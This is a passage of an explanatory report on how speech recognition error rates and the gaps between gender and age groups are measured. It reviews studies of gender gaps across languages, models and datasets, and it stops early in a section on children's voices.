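# Measuring gender and age gaps in speech recognition errors across languages

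## How are recognition errors, and the gaps between groups, measured?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software converts recorded speech into written text. Its error rates differ between women and men, between age groups and between accents. Researchers have tried to measure these gaps in many languages, and their results conflict. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) lists some studies that found recognition worse for women, some that found it better for women, and some where the result depended on the subgroup. The conflict comes partly from real differences between ASR systems and between languages, and partly from how researchers count errors and compare the counts between groups.

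How much an error harms the speaker depends on how the transcript is used. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, gives examples. Some employers score job interviews automatically, using commercial recognisers that transcribe second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers. Medical dictation software makes more errors on accented speech, and dictation errors include wrong drug names and doses. Voice assistants often fail completely for people who stutter.

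### Counting the errors

To score a recogniser, someone first writes down exactly what the speaker said. This human-checked text is the reference transcript. A program then lines up the recogniser's output against it and looks for the smallest number of changes that would turn the reference into the output. A change can be a substituted word, a deleted word or an inserted word. The word error rate (WER) is the total number of changes divided by the length of the reference:

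WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the reference)

Suppose a patient says "the nurse moved my appointment to Thursday" and the recogniser outputs "the nurse moved appointment to the Tuesday". It has dropped "my", added a second "the" and replaced "Thursday" with "Tuesday". Three errors in a seven-word reference give a WER of 43%.

Only one of those errors would send the patient to the clinic on the wrong day, but WER counts all three equally. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) object to this equal weighting in *Beyond Word Error Rate*. They tested measures that score how much the meaning has changed, and report that these reveal biases WER misses. But a meaning-based score needs a separate language model. K, Gopinath and colleagues (2024), in *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, point out that such models are expensive to train and may work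 poorly in languages with little data. Most comparisons between groups of speakers therefore still use WER.

WER can also exceed 100%, because the denominator counts only the words in the reference and nothing limits the number of insertions. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser writes "thank you for watching", the score is one substitution plus three insertions over one word, or 400%. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, report a milder case in Uneme, an endangered language of Nigeria. Their best recogniser scored 99.7% on natural speech and 162% on slow, word-by-word versions of selected sentences, though a different person recorded the slow versions, so the speaker changed along with the speaking style. Some recognisers also get stuck in loops, repeating the same phrase. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under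 Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) flags a transcript as a loop if it contains more than five repetitions of five-word strings or is more than three times as long as the reference. A few such transcripts can raise a small group's average considerably.

Researchers can calculate a group's average WER by pooling all the words its members spoke, averaging the error rates of individual recordings, or averaging within each speaker first, as Herron and colleagues recommend.

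### What changes with the language

WER requires an agreed definition of a word, but Japanese, Chinese and Thai put no spaces between words. Other languages build very long words. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) gives an example of a Tatar word that takes seven words to translate into English, so one wrong suffix in Tatar can raise WER as much as getting a whole English phrase wrong. The usual remedy is the character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters instead of words.

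WER and CER can also count acceptable differences in spelling, punctuation or script as errors. K and colleagues took pairs of sentences that a native speaker would accept as the same utterance and scored one against the other, so a good measure would return zero. For a nine-word English sentence whose two versions differed in British and American spelling, punctuation and one capital letter, WER was 44.4% and CER was 6.7%. For a Japanese sentence, the only difference was whether the word for "wife" was written as a Chinese character or in phonetic script. CER was 9.5%, but WER was 100% because a scorer that splits text at spaces treats the unbroken Japanese string as one word.

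Text normalisation removes some of these false errors by rewriting both texts in a standard form before scoring. In the English example, four of the nine words mismatch. Lower-casing and deleting punctuation fixes two of them and lowers WER to 22%, and a table of British and American spellings fixes the rest. But every language needs its own rules, and many languages have no established set. K and colleagues note that people who test many languages at once often skip normalisation or simplify it where no scheme exists, which skews the comparison between languages.

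In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) compared women's and men's error rates in 19 languages. They used WER for 17 of the languages and CER for Japanese and Yoruba. They converted all Russian and Serbian text to Cyrillic so that a correct word in the wrong alphabet would not count as an error. They also ran Whisper's official normaliser on the output of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser.

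Yoruba needs the exception because its spelling varies and it marks tone with accents on the vowels. A recogniser can get every consonant and vowel in a word right, but one wrong accent still makes the whole word count as an error. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the best Yoruba system had a WER of 78.8% and a CER of 30.5%. It got more than a third of the tones wrong, and far fewer of the consonants and basic vowels.

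There is some evidence that CER also matches readers' judgements more closely than WER does. K and colleagues had 20 people per language rate the output of four recognisers on 50 recordings, then checked how well each measure reproduced the raters' ranking. CER had a modest advantage in all three languages tested, with rank correlations of 0.75 for CER and 0.70 for WER in English, 0.51 and 0.47 in Malayalam, and 0.46 and 0.41 in Arabic. But CER has weaknesses too. A Chinese character carries far more information than a Latin letter, and a Mandarin sentence in simplified characters scores a CER of 37.5% against the same sentence in traditional ones. A CER of 10% in Japanese and a WER of 10% in Spanish are therefore different quantities, and the difference between them is not meaningful.

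False errors also distort the gap between two groups within one language, even when they affect both groups equally. Suppose a recogniser really gets 10% of men's words wrong and 12% of women's, so women's rate is a fifth higher. If spelling mismatches add ten points to both rates, they become 20% and 22%. The difference is still two points, but women's rate is now only a tenth higher.

### Absolute gaps, relative gaps and ratios

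The absolute gap is one group's error rate minus another's, in percentage points. The relative gap is the absolute gap divided by the error rate of the comparison group. Attanasio and colleagues take men as the comparison group, so their formula is

relative gap = 100 × (women's rate − men's rate) / men's rate

and a positive result means more errors for women. They chose it because recognisers are far better in some languages than in others, and an absolute gap would mostly reflect the languages with high error rates. The choice has a price, which they spell out. A relative gap of 10% is 0.2 points where men's WER is 2%, and 2 points where it is 20%. In the first language women get one extra error in 500 words. In the second they get one in 50, and on a chart of relative gaps the two languages look identical.

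The size of a relative gap also depends on the comparison group. If the error rate is 12% for women and 10% for men, women's rate is 20% above men's, men's rate is 17% below women's, and women's rate is 9% above the average of the two. Researchers report all three figures under similar names. Herron and colleagues, for instance, measure each group against the whole dataset, then take the difference between the best and worst groups.

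For more than two groups, many researchers report the max/min ratio, which is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. With two groups, it gives the same information as a relative gap, since a ratio of 1.2 means the worse group's error rate is 20% higher than the better group's.

Ratios and absolute gaps can move in opposite directions. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, built a recogniser from Whisper's large model and a language model, then removed layers from the Whisper part to reduce the computation it needed. They tested each version on Fair-Speech, which contains English recordings from 593 people in the United States. The table gives the error rates for the two ethnic groups they tracked throughout.

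| Layers removed | WER, Black speakers | WER, Asian speakers | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

Removing eight layers nearly doubled the absolute gap in error rates between the groups, but the ratio fell slightly because both rates rose so much. Reporting only the ratio would therefore make the disparity look slightly smaller. High error rates also limit how large the ratio can be. If the better group's rate is 60%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67 unless insertions push the worse group's rate past 100%. Conversely, the ratio can rise when a recogniser improves. With all layers in place, extra training cut the overall WER from 21.6% to 17.7% and raised the ratio from 1.99 to 2.20. Kolluri and colleagues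 made the error rate of the worst-served group their primary measure and reported the gap and the ratio next to it. That seems the right order, because a reader who has the raw rates can work out any other figure.

### Why a ratio grows with more groups and fewer people

Every measured error rate depends partly on chance, including who happened to volunteer and which sentences they were given. The max/min ratio divides the highest group error rate by the lowest, so these chance differences tend to push it above 1 even when the recogniser works equally well for every group.

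Chance alone produces a larger gap between the highest and lowest error rates when more groups are compared. Suppose the true WER is 10% in every group and each measured rate has a standard error of one point. With two groups, say women and men, the higher rate will exceed the lower by about 1.1 points on average, a ratio of about 1.12. With six age bands, the average gap between the highest and lowest rates will be about 2.5 points, a ratio of about 1.29. With a quarter as many speakers in each band, the standard error doubles and the ratio rises to about 1.7. A reader who compared these figures would wrongly conclude that the recogniser has a worse problem with age than with gender.

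Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked this out for machine learning in general. They simulated 5,000 people, divided them evenly into anything from five to 150 groups, and computed six common summaries of the disparity between groups. All six came out too high on average, the max/min ratio among them, and the excess grew with the number of groups. For one summary, the variance between groups, they give the excess exactly:

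expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

The remedy is to estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Intervals around such a figure are usually computed with the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recomputes the figure each time. This redrawing adds more noise, which must also be subtracted. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people and identical true accuracy, the ordinary 95% intervals did not contain the true variance of zero in any of 1,000 runs. With both sources of noise subtracted, they contained it 99.7% of the time.

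Speech researchers only partly guard against this bias. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, compute the max/min ratio over groups with at least 50 recordings and give an interval for each group's WER. The threshold excludes the noisiest groups, but the ratio is still biased upward, and 50 recordings may come from very few people. The accent groups in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* range from 1,343 recordings for the United States to 53 each for Scotland and Africa, so the small groups are more likely to have the highest or lowest error rate by chance alone. A higher threshold would reduce this problem, but, as Lum and colleagues warn, it would also exclude groups that already get little attention.

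### Counting unusable transcripts

All the measures so far compare averages, which don't show how often users get a transcript too inaccurate to work with. Attanasio and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the error level at which a transcript becomes useless for a given purpose, then calculating the share of each group's recordings that exceeds it.

They tried this with Whisper on the Arabic and Dutch parts of Fleurs, a multilingual set of read sentences. If transcripts with a WER above 20% were unusable, women and men would be equally affected in Dutch. In Arabic, 40% of women's recordings and half of men's would be unusable. At a threshold of about 40%, the Arabic shares become equal.

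The result depends on the threshold, which in turn depends on how the transcript will be used. Someone skimming a meeting transcript can tolerate errors that would be dangerous in a prescription. It is sensible to plot the share for every possible threshold, as Attanasio and colleagues did, so that readers can choose their own. A threshold can also be applied to group averages. Kolluri and colleagues treated a model as usable while its overall WER stayed at or below 40%. With six layers removed, the overall WER was 32.0%, well within that limit, but the WER for Black speakers was 42.8%, which exceeded it.

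### Five Dutch recognisers and the measures that rank them

*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) used Dutch speech to check whether the measures mostly agree, in which case it would matter little which one is chosen. It tested five recognisers. Three were versions of one model trained on about 430 hours of speech by adult native speakers: one on the plain audio, one with sped-up and slowed-down copies added, and one with parts of the sound spectrum altered as well. The other two were the small version of Whisper as released and the same model after further training on that Dutch speech. The test speakers were native children, native teenagers, non-native teenagers, non-native adults and people over 65. Each group both read aloud and talked to a machine.

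For each recogniser, they computed the gap between every group and a reference group, in absolute and relative terms, and averaged the gaps. They did this with two references: the group with the lowest WER, which was the native teenagers, and a "norm" group of adult native speakers like those in the training data.

The more accurate models sometimes had larger gaps between groups. The altered training audio lowered the average WER from 44.6% to 39.3%, but on read speech the average relative gap to the best group rose from 108% to 128%. WER for the native teenagers fell from 21.5% to 18.4%, while WER for the non-native adults stayed at about 57%. On read speech, Whisper as released had the highest average WER of the five models and the smallest average gap by every measure. Its gap was smaller largely because it made more errors on the speakers whom the other models recognized well.

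The choice of reference group could reverse a ranking. When people talked to a machine, untuned Whisper had the largest average gap of the five systems when measured against the best group, 18.9 points, but by far the smallest when measured against the norm group, 1.6 points. Whisper had a WER of 54.1% on the norm group's own speech, which was recorded in telephone conversations, so almost any group looks well served by comparison.

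Patel and colleagues also found that every group had recordings with no errors and recordings with extremely high WER, and that the median WER was mostly lower than the mean. They recommend reporting the median and the standard deviation, splitting results by group and by type of speech, and measuring bias as a relative gap to the group with the lowest WER. Using the lowest-WER group as the baseline is practical because nobody can pick a norm group that matches the training data if the developer has not released that data. But as described above, a relative gap does not show how many words the difference amounts to, and the group with the lowest WER may be lowest partly by chance.

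### Confounds

Even a well-chosen measure does not explain what causes a gap. The cause may be a confound, a factor that affects errors and is more common in one group than in another, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the group itself. Herron and colleagues give the example of Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. Suppose that, by chance, one man in 20 in a test set has the disease and one woman in 100. With invented error rates of 50% for people with Parkinson's and 10% for everyone else, regardless of gender, men average 12.0% and women 10.4%. The disease accounts for the entire 1.6-point gap.

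Whether to remove such a gap depends on the question. The 1.6 points are a real difference in how well the product served the men in this test, and should stay if that is what is being measured. But they are misleading as evidence that male voices are harder to recognise, and an engineer who responded by adding more male speech to the training data would be fixing the wrong thing. Herron and colleagues make a similar point about wording. Giving everyone comparable sentences isolates the effect of the voice, but if two groups use different words in daily life, the test misses errors they will meet outside the laboratory.

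### Where the labels come from

Measuring gaps also requires assigning speakers to groups, and most often the speakers do this themselves. The paid speakers in Fair-Speech were asked for their gender, age, ethnicity, first language and economic background. Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings, lets donors state their gender, age and accent, but many do not. In the Danish test set that Kolluri and colleagues used, 1,330 of 2,684 recordings had a gender label, and only 299 of those came from women. People who fill in a profile may differ from those who skip it. Herron and colleagues also count Common Voice among the corpora with unreliable demographic labels.

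Public records are another source of gender labels. VoxPopuli consists of speeches in the European Parliament, and its labels come from the Parliament's multimedia website. In other studies, listeners guess a speaker's gender from the voice, and their guess can differ from the gender the speaker would report.

Age labels usually come in bands that differ between corpora. Common Voice uses ten-year bands. The Dutch corpus that Patel and colleagues tested has children aged 6 to 13, teenagers and people over 65, whereas Fair-Speech has no children and no old adults, so an "age gap" may compare different age groups in different corpora.

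Gender labels are mostly binary. Common Voice offers an "Other" category that groups several identities. Attanasio and colleagues could use it in only five languages, with between 8 and 86 recordings in each, and they call those results exploratory.

Some studies use the term "sex" and others "gender". The argument for "sex" is that vocal tract length and pitch range depend partly on the body. But speakers also learn how to use their voices. Women's and men's pitch, for example, is much closer together in Japanese than in English. *Beyond the binary* (2024), a review of 107 papers from the speech conference Interspeech, checked whether each paper defined its term, and whether it distinguished sex from gender and a speaker's own gender from the one listeners perceive. Datasets seldom allow these distinctions. If a corpus has a single field that speakers filled in themselves, an analyst cannot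 separate anatomy from identity or habit, whichever term the study uses.

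## Do recognisers make more errors for women or for men, and does the language matter?

No study has found a direction that holds across languages, and published results have disagreed for more than twenty years.

Adda-Decker and Lamel (2005), in *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?*, tested recognisers on 20 hours of prepared broadcast speech and spontaneous telephone speech in American English and French. Women had the lower word error rate in every condition, by 0.7% to 7%. They then looked for causes in how people spoke. In 4,000 hours of training speech, women kept more consistently to standard pronunciations. Men filled more of their pauses with sounds such as "um" and repeated themselves more often.

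*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) found the opposite, with a higher overall WER for women. Tatman used videos from the "accent tag", an internet craze in which people say where they are from and read out a list of words. She checked YouTube's captions by hand for eight women and eight men from each of five regions: California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. The gap was largest in New Zealand and New England, and the captions were not reliably better for women in any region.

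Both results may be right, because the speech was so different. The accent tag uses words that people pronounce in several ways, such as "caramel" and "route", and speakers read them one at a time, so the recogniser has no surrounding sentence to use as context. Someone reading a list also has little reason to say "um" or start again, which is one of the habits that may have increased errors for men on the telephone.

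Tatman had posted the finding online before the paper appeared. In a statement published by Daily Dot, Google replied that the sample was small and that its own 2015 test had found a WER 10% lower for women. *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) soon weakened the result. It compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech on four American dialects and found no reliable gender difference in either system.

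### Character errors in 27 languages

Results from English and French alone cannot show whether the language matters. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) compared errors for women and men in 27 languages. It tested MMS, Meta's recogniser for 1,107 languages, which was trained on recordings of people reading the New Testament. Most of the readers appear to be men, so the team checked whether MMS made more errors for women. They measured its character error rate (CER) on the development set of Fleurs, then repeated the test with a recogniser trained on Fleurs recordings.

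Averaged over the 27 languages, MMS had a CER of 12.4% for women and 12.3% for men. Men had the higher rate in 14 languages and women in 13. The table shows five languages from each group.

| Language | Recordings (women / men) | MMS, women | MMS, men | Fleurs-trained, women | Fleurs-trained, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 150 / 296 | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.5% | 6.9% |
| Swahili | 59 / 152 | 11.1% | 6.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
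| Kyrgyz | 273 / 149 | 12.1% | 7.9% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| Fula | 107 / 166 | 29.0% | 26.2% | 21.4% | 11.0% |
| Spanish | 130 / 278 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| English | 245 / 149 | 10.7% | 10.9% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| Finnish | 352 / 63 | 7.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Greek | 125 / 146 | 9.3% | 13.1% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Khmer | 98 / 228 | 22.8% | 27.6% | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| Marathi | 148 / 295 | 9.3% | 15.0% | 4.8% | 9.9% |

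In the original table, the column headings for the individual languages are in the wrong order. They read female, male, overall, but the figures run overall, female, male. The Finnish row confirms this. Its MMS figures are 7.6%, 7.1% and 10.2%, and with 352 recordings of women and 63 of men, only 7.6% can be the overall rate.

The averages for women and men are nearly equal, but the gaps within individual languages can be large. MMS's error rate was 61% higher for men than for women in Marathi, and 71% higher for women than for men in Swahili. In 24 of the 27 languages, both recognisers made more errors for the same gender. They disagreed in Bulgarian and Telugu, and in Gujarati the Fleurs-trained model did equally well on both groups. The two models were trained on different transcribed recordings, so their agreement suggests that which gender has more errors depends more on the test recordings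 than on the training data.

With only one test set per language, a gender gap could come from the language or from the particular people recorded. There are two reasons to suspect the speakers. First, the gap often reverses between closely related languages. MMS made more errors for women in Kyrgyz but for men in Kazakh, and the gap also reverses between Polish and Russian and between Hindi and Marathi. If the sounds or grammar of a language caused the gap, related languages should tend to show the same one. Second, Fleurs has very few speakers in many languages. It does not identify them, so Attanasio and colleagues used software to group similar voices, and found about four men and six women in the French part. With so few speakers, one person with a poor microphone can change which gender has the higher error rate.

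### Whisper and SeamlessM4T on three datasets

A study has to test the same language on several datasets to separate the effect of the language from that of the recordings. Attanasio and colleagues did this in 2024 with the large versions of two then-current models, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a Meta model that both transcribes and translates. They tested 19 languages from eight families. Fleurs and Common Voice supplied read speech in all 19, and VoxPopuli supplied parliamentary speeches, which the study classes as spontaneous, in 11. To keep the comparison fair, they repeatedly drew equal numbers of recordings from women and men.

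On average across languages, both models made fewer errors for women on Fleurs and VoxPopuli, but not on Common Voice. Fleurs and Common Voice cover the same 19 languages, so language alone cannot determine which gender has more errors. The table gives the average absolute gaps, with the spread across languages in brackets. A minus sign means fewer errors for women.

| Dataset | Languages averaged | Whisper (points) | SeamlessM4T (points) |
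|---|---|---|---|
| Fleurs | 9 | −1.00 (1.9) | −0.81 (0.7) |
| VoxPopuli | 11 | −0.10 (2.2) | −0.27 (2.2) |
| Common Voice | 19 | +1.06 (5.3) | +1.05 (3.3) |

In five of the six cases the spread is larger than the average, so the average is a poor guide to any particular language. In relative terms, SeamlessM4T's gaps on Fleurs mostly stayed within about 10% in either direction. On Common Voice, wide gaps favoured women in some languages and men in others. Slovak had one of the larger gaps, with more errors for women, while in Italian error rates were about the same for both.

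The average gap between women and men even changes direction within a single dataset. On the test part of Common Voice, Whisper's error rate was 1.2 points higher for women and SeamlessM4T's was 2.0 points higher. On the training part, women's error rates were lower, by 0.7 points for Whisper and 1.2 points for SeamlessM4T. Different people recorded the two parts. The developers may also have used the training part to train their models, since both models transcribed it more accurately and neither developer has published a list of its training data.

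The gaps were smaller in the parliamentary speeches than in read speech, although Attanasio and colleagues had expected more variation in the speeches, where people choose their own words. The two models also gave similar gaps in most of the languages, including Hungarian, Spanish, French, Dutch, Czech and German. But parliamentary speeches are a special kind of spontaneous speech, because politicians practise speaking in public and do it in a formal setting with good microphones. We can infer little from this result about telephone calls like those in which Adda-Decker and Lamel found men hesitating and repeating themselves.

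The next table shows the error rate, relative to men's, for the Common Voice speakers who chose "Other" as their gender.

| Language | "Other" speakers | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 8 | +5% | +53% |
| German | 17 | +37% | +17% |
| English | 33 | 0% | +39% |
| Spanish | 42 | −2% | +11% |
| French | 19 | +5% | −1% |

Most of the figures indicate more errors for these speakers, and several of the gaps are larger than those between women and men. But the two models' results differ widely on the same recordings, most of all in Catalan. The figures justify collecting more data but are too unstable to support a claim about any one language.

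### Pitch, loudness, speaking rate and wording

Pitch is an obvious possible cause of a gender gap in errors, because women's voices are higher on average. In a small experiment in 2017, Tatman took a recording of a woman reading the accent-tag words into a headset microphone and shifted its pitch up and down by as much as 60 hertz in steps of 20, which gave seven versions. YouTube's recogniser made nine errors in the 434 words across all seven versions. Pitch had no significant effect, but with so few errors the experiment was unlikely to detect one, and it used only one voice.

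Attanasio and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap by measuring average pitch, loudness and speaking rate in every recording. Women and men differed in pitch in every language and dataset, and usually in loudness and speaking rate too. The researchers then checked whether languages with a bigger difference in one of these features also had a bigger gap in errors. They ran 18 checks, one for each combination of three features, three datasets and two models.

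Four of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, but they showed no consistent pattern. SeamlessM4T's gap correlated strongly with pitch on VoxPopuli (−0.83) but not on Fleurs (−0.06). Its gap correlated positively with speaking rate on Fleurs (0.62) but negatively on Common Voice (−0.51), although both datasets contain read speech. Speaking rate was also hard to measure because the study had no tool that counts syllables in all 19 languages. It instead counted the fragments into which Whisper splits text, and Whisper splits words into more fragments in languages that are less common in its training data.

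The team also used regression to predict the error rate of individual sentences from the three features, which explained 3% of the variation on average and 20% at most. They then predicted it from the wording, measured by counts of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, the number of names, and the share of content words. These measures explained 9% on average and 35% at most. The study concludes that neither sound nor wording explains the gender gaps.

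These low percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Error rates vary greatly from sentence to sentence for reasons unrelated to gender. If their standard deviation is 20 points and women's average is one point above men's, gender accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation. A feature that explains 3% of the variation could therefore produce the whole gap, provided that women and men differ in that feature. The comparison across languages addresses the gap more directly, but it has only 11 or 19 data points and measures the features crudely. It rules out a simple rule such as "higher voices get more errors everywhere", but pitch or wording could still matter in a particular dataset.

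The wording test showed that in several languages, women and men had read different mixtures of words, even in the datasets of read speech. The collectors had not made sure that both groups got comparable sentences.

### Inside Whisper

Attanasio and colleagues then looked for a possible explanation inside Whisper. Its encoder turns sound into a long series of numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into text. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the encoder's numbers whether the speaker was a woman or a man. They trained a separate probe for each of 1,000 positions, covering roughly the first ten seconds of a recording, and scored how well the probes did while the person was talking. They did this only for Whisper on Common Voice.

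The probes could separate women from men fairly easily, though this varied by language. Their success was almost unrelated to the error rate for either gender alone (correlations of 0.13 for men and about zero for women), but it had a correlation of −0.65 with the relative gap. In languages where the probes told the genders apart more easily, error rates tended to be lower for women relative to men.

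This is the strongest pattern in the study, but it rests on 19 points. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to −0.85, so the true relation could be anything from weak to very strong. The interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the languages as independent and six of them are Romance languages. Some of the points are also uncertain because they come from few women. The Slovak recordings came from 58 men and 13 women, and the Serbian ones from 39 men and 11 women.

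A correlation like this also has more than one possible cause. The encoder may process women's speech better when it represents gender clearly. Alternatively, the probe's accuracy and the error gap may both depend on who made the recordings. If a few people supplied most of a language's recordings, a probe could do well by learning their voices, and the gap would depend on how well Whisper recognised those same people.

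Attanasio and colleagues suggest that making gender harder to detect in the encoder might reduce disparities. But if the correlation were causal, that change would raise women's errors relative to men's, which would narrow the gap in languages where recognisers make more errors for men and widen it where they make more for women.

### The share of women in the training data

In 2017, Tatman suspected that the training data caused the gender gap in errors, noting that about 69% of the speech in TIMIT, a widely used English corpus, comes from men. A simple test is to train the same recogniser on different proportions of women's and men's speech and measure its errors for each group.

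In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) varied the share of women in the data used to fine-tune the small version of Whisper. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, and Whisper had already been trained on 680,000 hours of audio. The researchers made 11 training sets from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks read by volunteers. Each set had 2,671 chapters, and the sets ranged from no women to only women. They tested every resulting model on the same 17 women and 16 men. In the table, a positive gap means more errors for women.

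| Women's share of fine-tuning chapters | WER, women | WER, men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | +2.62 |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | +0.06 |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | −1.47 |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | −0.46 |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | −0.79 |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | +0.78 |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | −0.44 |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | −0.09 |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | −0.19 |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | −0.64 |
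| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | −1.26 |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | −1.89 |

The share of women in the fine-tuning data does not control the gap. Women's errors do not fall steadily as that share rises, and men's drift upwards only towards the bottom of the table. Fine-tuning on men alone left almost no gap. Going from 70% to 80% women raised the error rate for women by two points and for men by two and a half. ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that the best compromise is about 60–70% women, and that a balanced set is not automatically the fairest.

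A simpler explanation for the jumps is the choice of readers in each training set. In an earlier study of the same audiobooks, *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) trained two recognisers on sets that were each half women and half men but had different randomly chosen readers. Overall WER was 9.31% for one and 7.65% for the other, and women's WER was 10.2% and 8.3% respectively. Starting the training from different random settings, with the same readers, made no significant difference. Changing the readers while keeping the gender mix fixed can therefore move error rates by almost two points, which is about as large as the jumps between neighbouring rows in the table, where ElGhazaly and colleagues report one training set per mix. The low rates at 70% may mean only that this set happened to contain readers who resembled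 the test speakers. Testing this would require several random sets at each percentage.

ElGhazaly and colleagues also looked for other explanations. The text in all the training sets was about equally difficult and about equally similar in meaning to the test text. They think pitch plays a part, because the balanced sets cover a wider range of pitches. That might explain some of the trouble with the most unbalanced sets, but it cannot easily explain the two-point jump between 70% and 80%, since the range of pitches in those two sets must be nearly the same.

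The first two rows of the table deserve more attention than the recommended 60–70%. Fine-tuning on men's chapters alone cut women's WER by 3.2 points and men's by only 0.7. This closed the gap without adding any recordings of women. Much of the original gap must therefore have come from something that training on men's recordings could fix, perhaps the style of old books or LibriSpeech's transcription conventions. With 33 test speakers this is only a hint, but it is a reason not to assume that women's voices cause the extra errors on their recordings.

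A recogniser trained from scratch on speech from only one gender can make more errors for the other. Garnerin and colleagues trained one model on men only and another on women only. The men-only model had a WER of 9.1% for men and 14.7% for women. The women-only model had a WER of 10.9% for women and 12.7% for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the training data included both genders, the proportion of each had only a mild effect.

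| Women's share of training books | WER, women | WER, men |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Men had the lower error rate at every mix, though the gap was significant only at 30%. The same team had earlier found more errors for women in French broadcasts, where they were 35% of the speakers. Together with the results for MMS, which was trained mostly on men's speech and showed no average gap, these experiments suggest that a recogniser needs training speech from a fair number of women, and that past some point their exact share matters less than which speakers are included.

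### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models do not consistently make more errors for one gender either, and many of the gaps are small. *AHELM* (2025), a broad test of models that take audio as input, found no significant difference between women and men in most cases. The largest gaps appear on particular datasets, with more errors for women on some and for men on others.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) found a higher WER for men with every recogniser and in every analysis, including after adjustment for age, but the difference was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. In 2005, Adda-Decker and Lamel also found more errors for men in American English. For the languages of Spain and Portugal and some of their neighbours, most of the current models in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition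 Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) did better on men, though SeamlessM4T did slightly better on women.

The sharpest contrast comes from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, which tested recent recognisers that use a language model to write the transcript. On Common Voice, the best of them was the larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, with a WER of 8.0% for both women and men. No model's WER on that dataset was more than 1.12 times as high for one gender as for the other. On Fair-Speech, the same recognisers had much higher WERs for men than for women.

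| Model | Fair-Speech, women | Fair-Speech, men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 3.6% | 8.8% | 2.42 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 3.1% | 6.8% | 2.18 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.6% | 9.1% | 1.95 |

The study's explanation is that Fair-Speech's controlled prompts reveal an effect of the voice that the varied sentences of Common Voice hide. This is hard to accept as it stands, because random variation in the sentences would make both groups' error rates noisier but would not remove a twofold difference. To hide it, women would have to have read much harder sentences than men. Herron and colleagues found a similar gap on Fair-Speech and remarked on its size. Men's error rate was about 100% higher than women's, a far larger gap than in comparable studies, including those by Attanasio and colleagues and by ElGhazaly and colleagues. Because the same model shows no gap on another dataset, a gap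 this large suggests that the cause lies in how Fair-Speech was put together.

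## How do error rates change with the speaker's age?

Recognisers make many more errors on young children's speech than on teenagers'. Error rates often rise again after 65, but this rise varies between studies, and in some data the rates stay flat or fall.

### How the voice changes

A child's vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, is shorter than an adult's and resonates at higher frequencies. For a neutral vowel it behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, whose lowest resonance is

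resonance = speed of sound / (4 × length)

Sound travels at about 350 metres per second in the warm air of the throat. At that speed, the lowest resonance is 500 hertz in a vocal tract 17.5 centimetres long, typical of a man, and 700 hertz in a child's tract of 12.5 centimetres. Vowels differ mainly in their resonances, so a recogniser trained only on adults can mistake one of a child's vowels for another.

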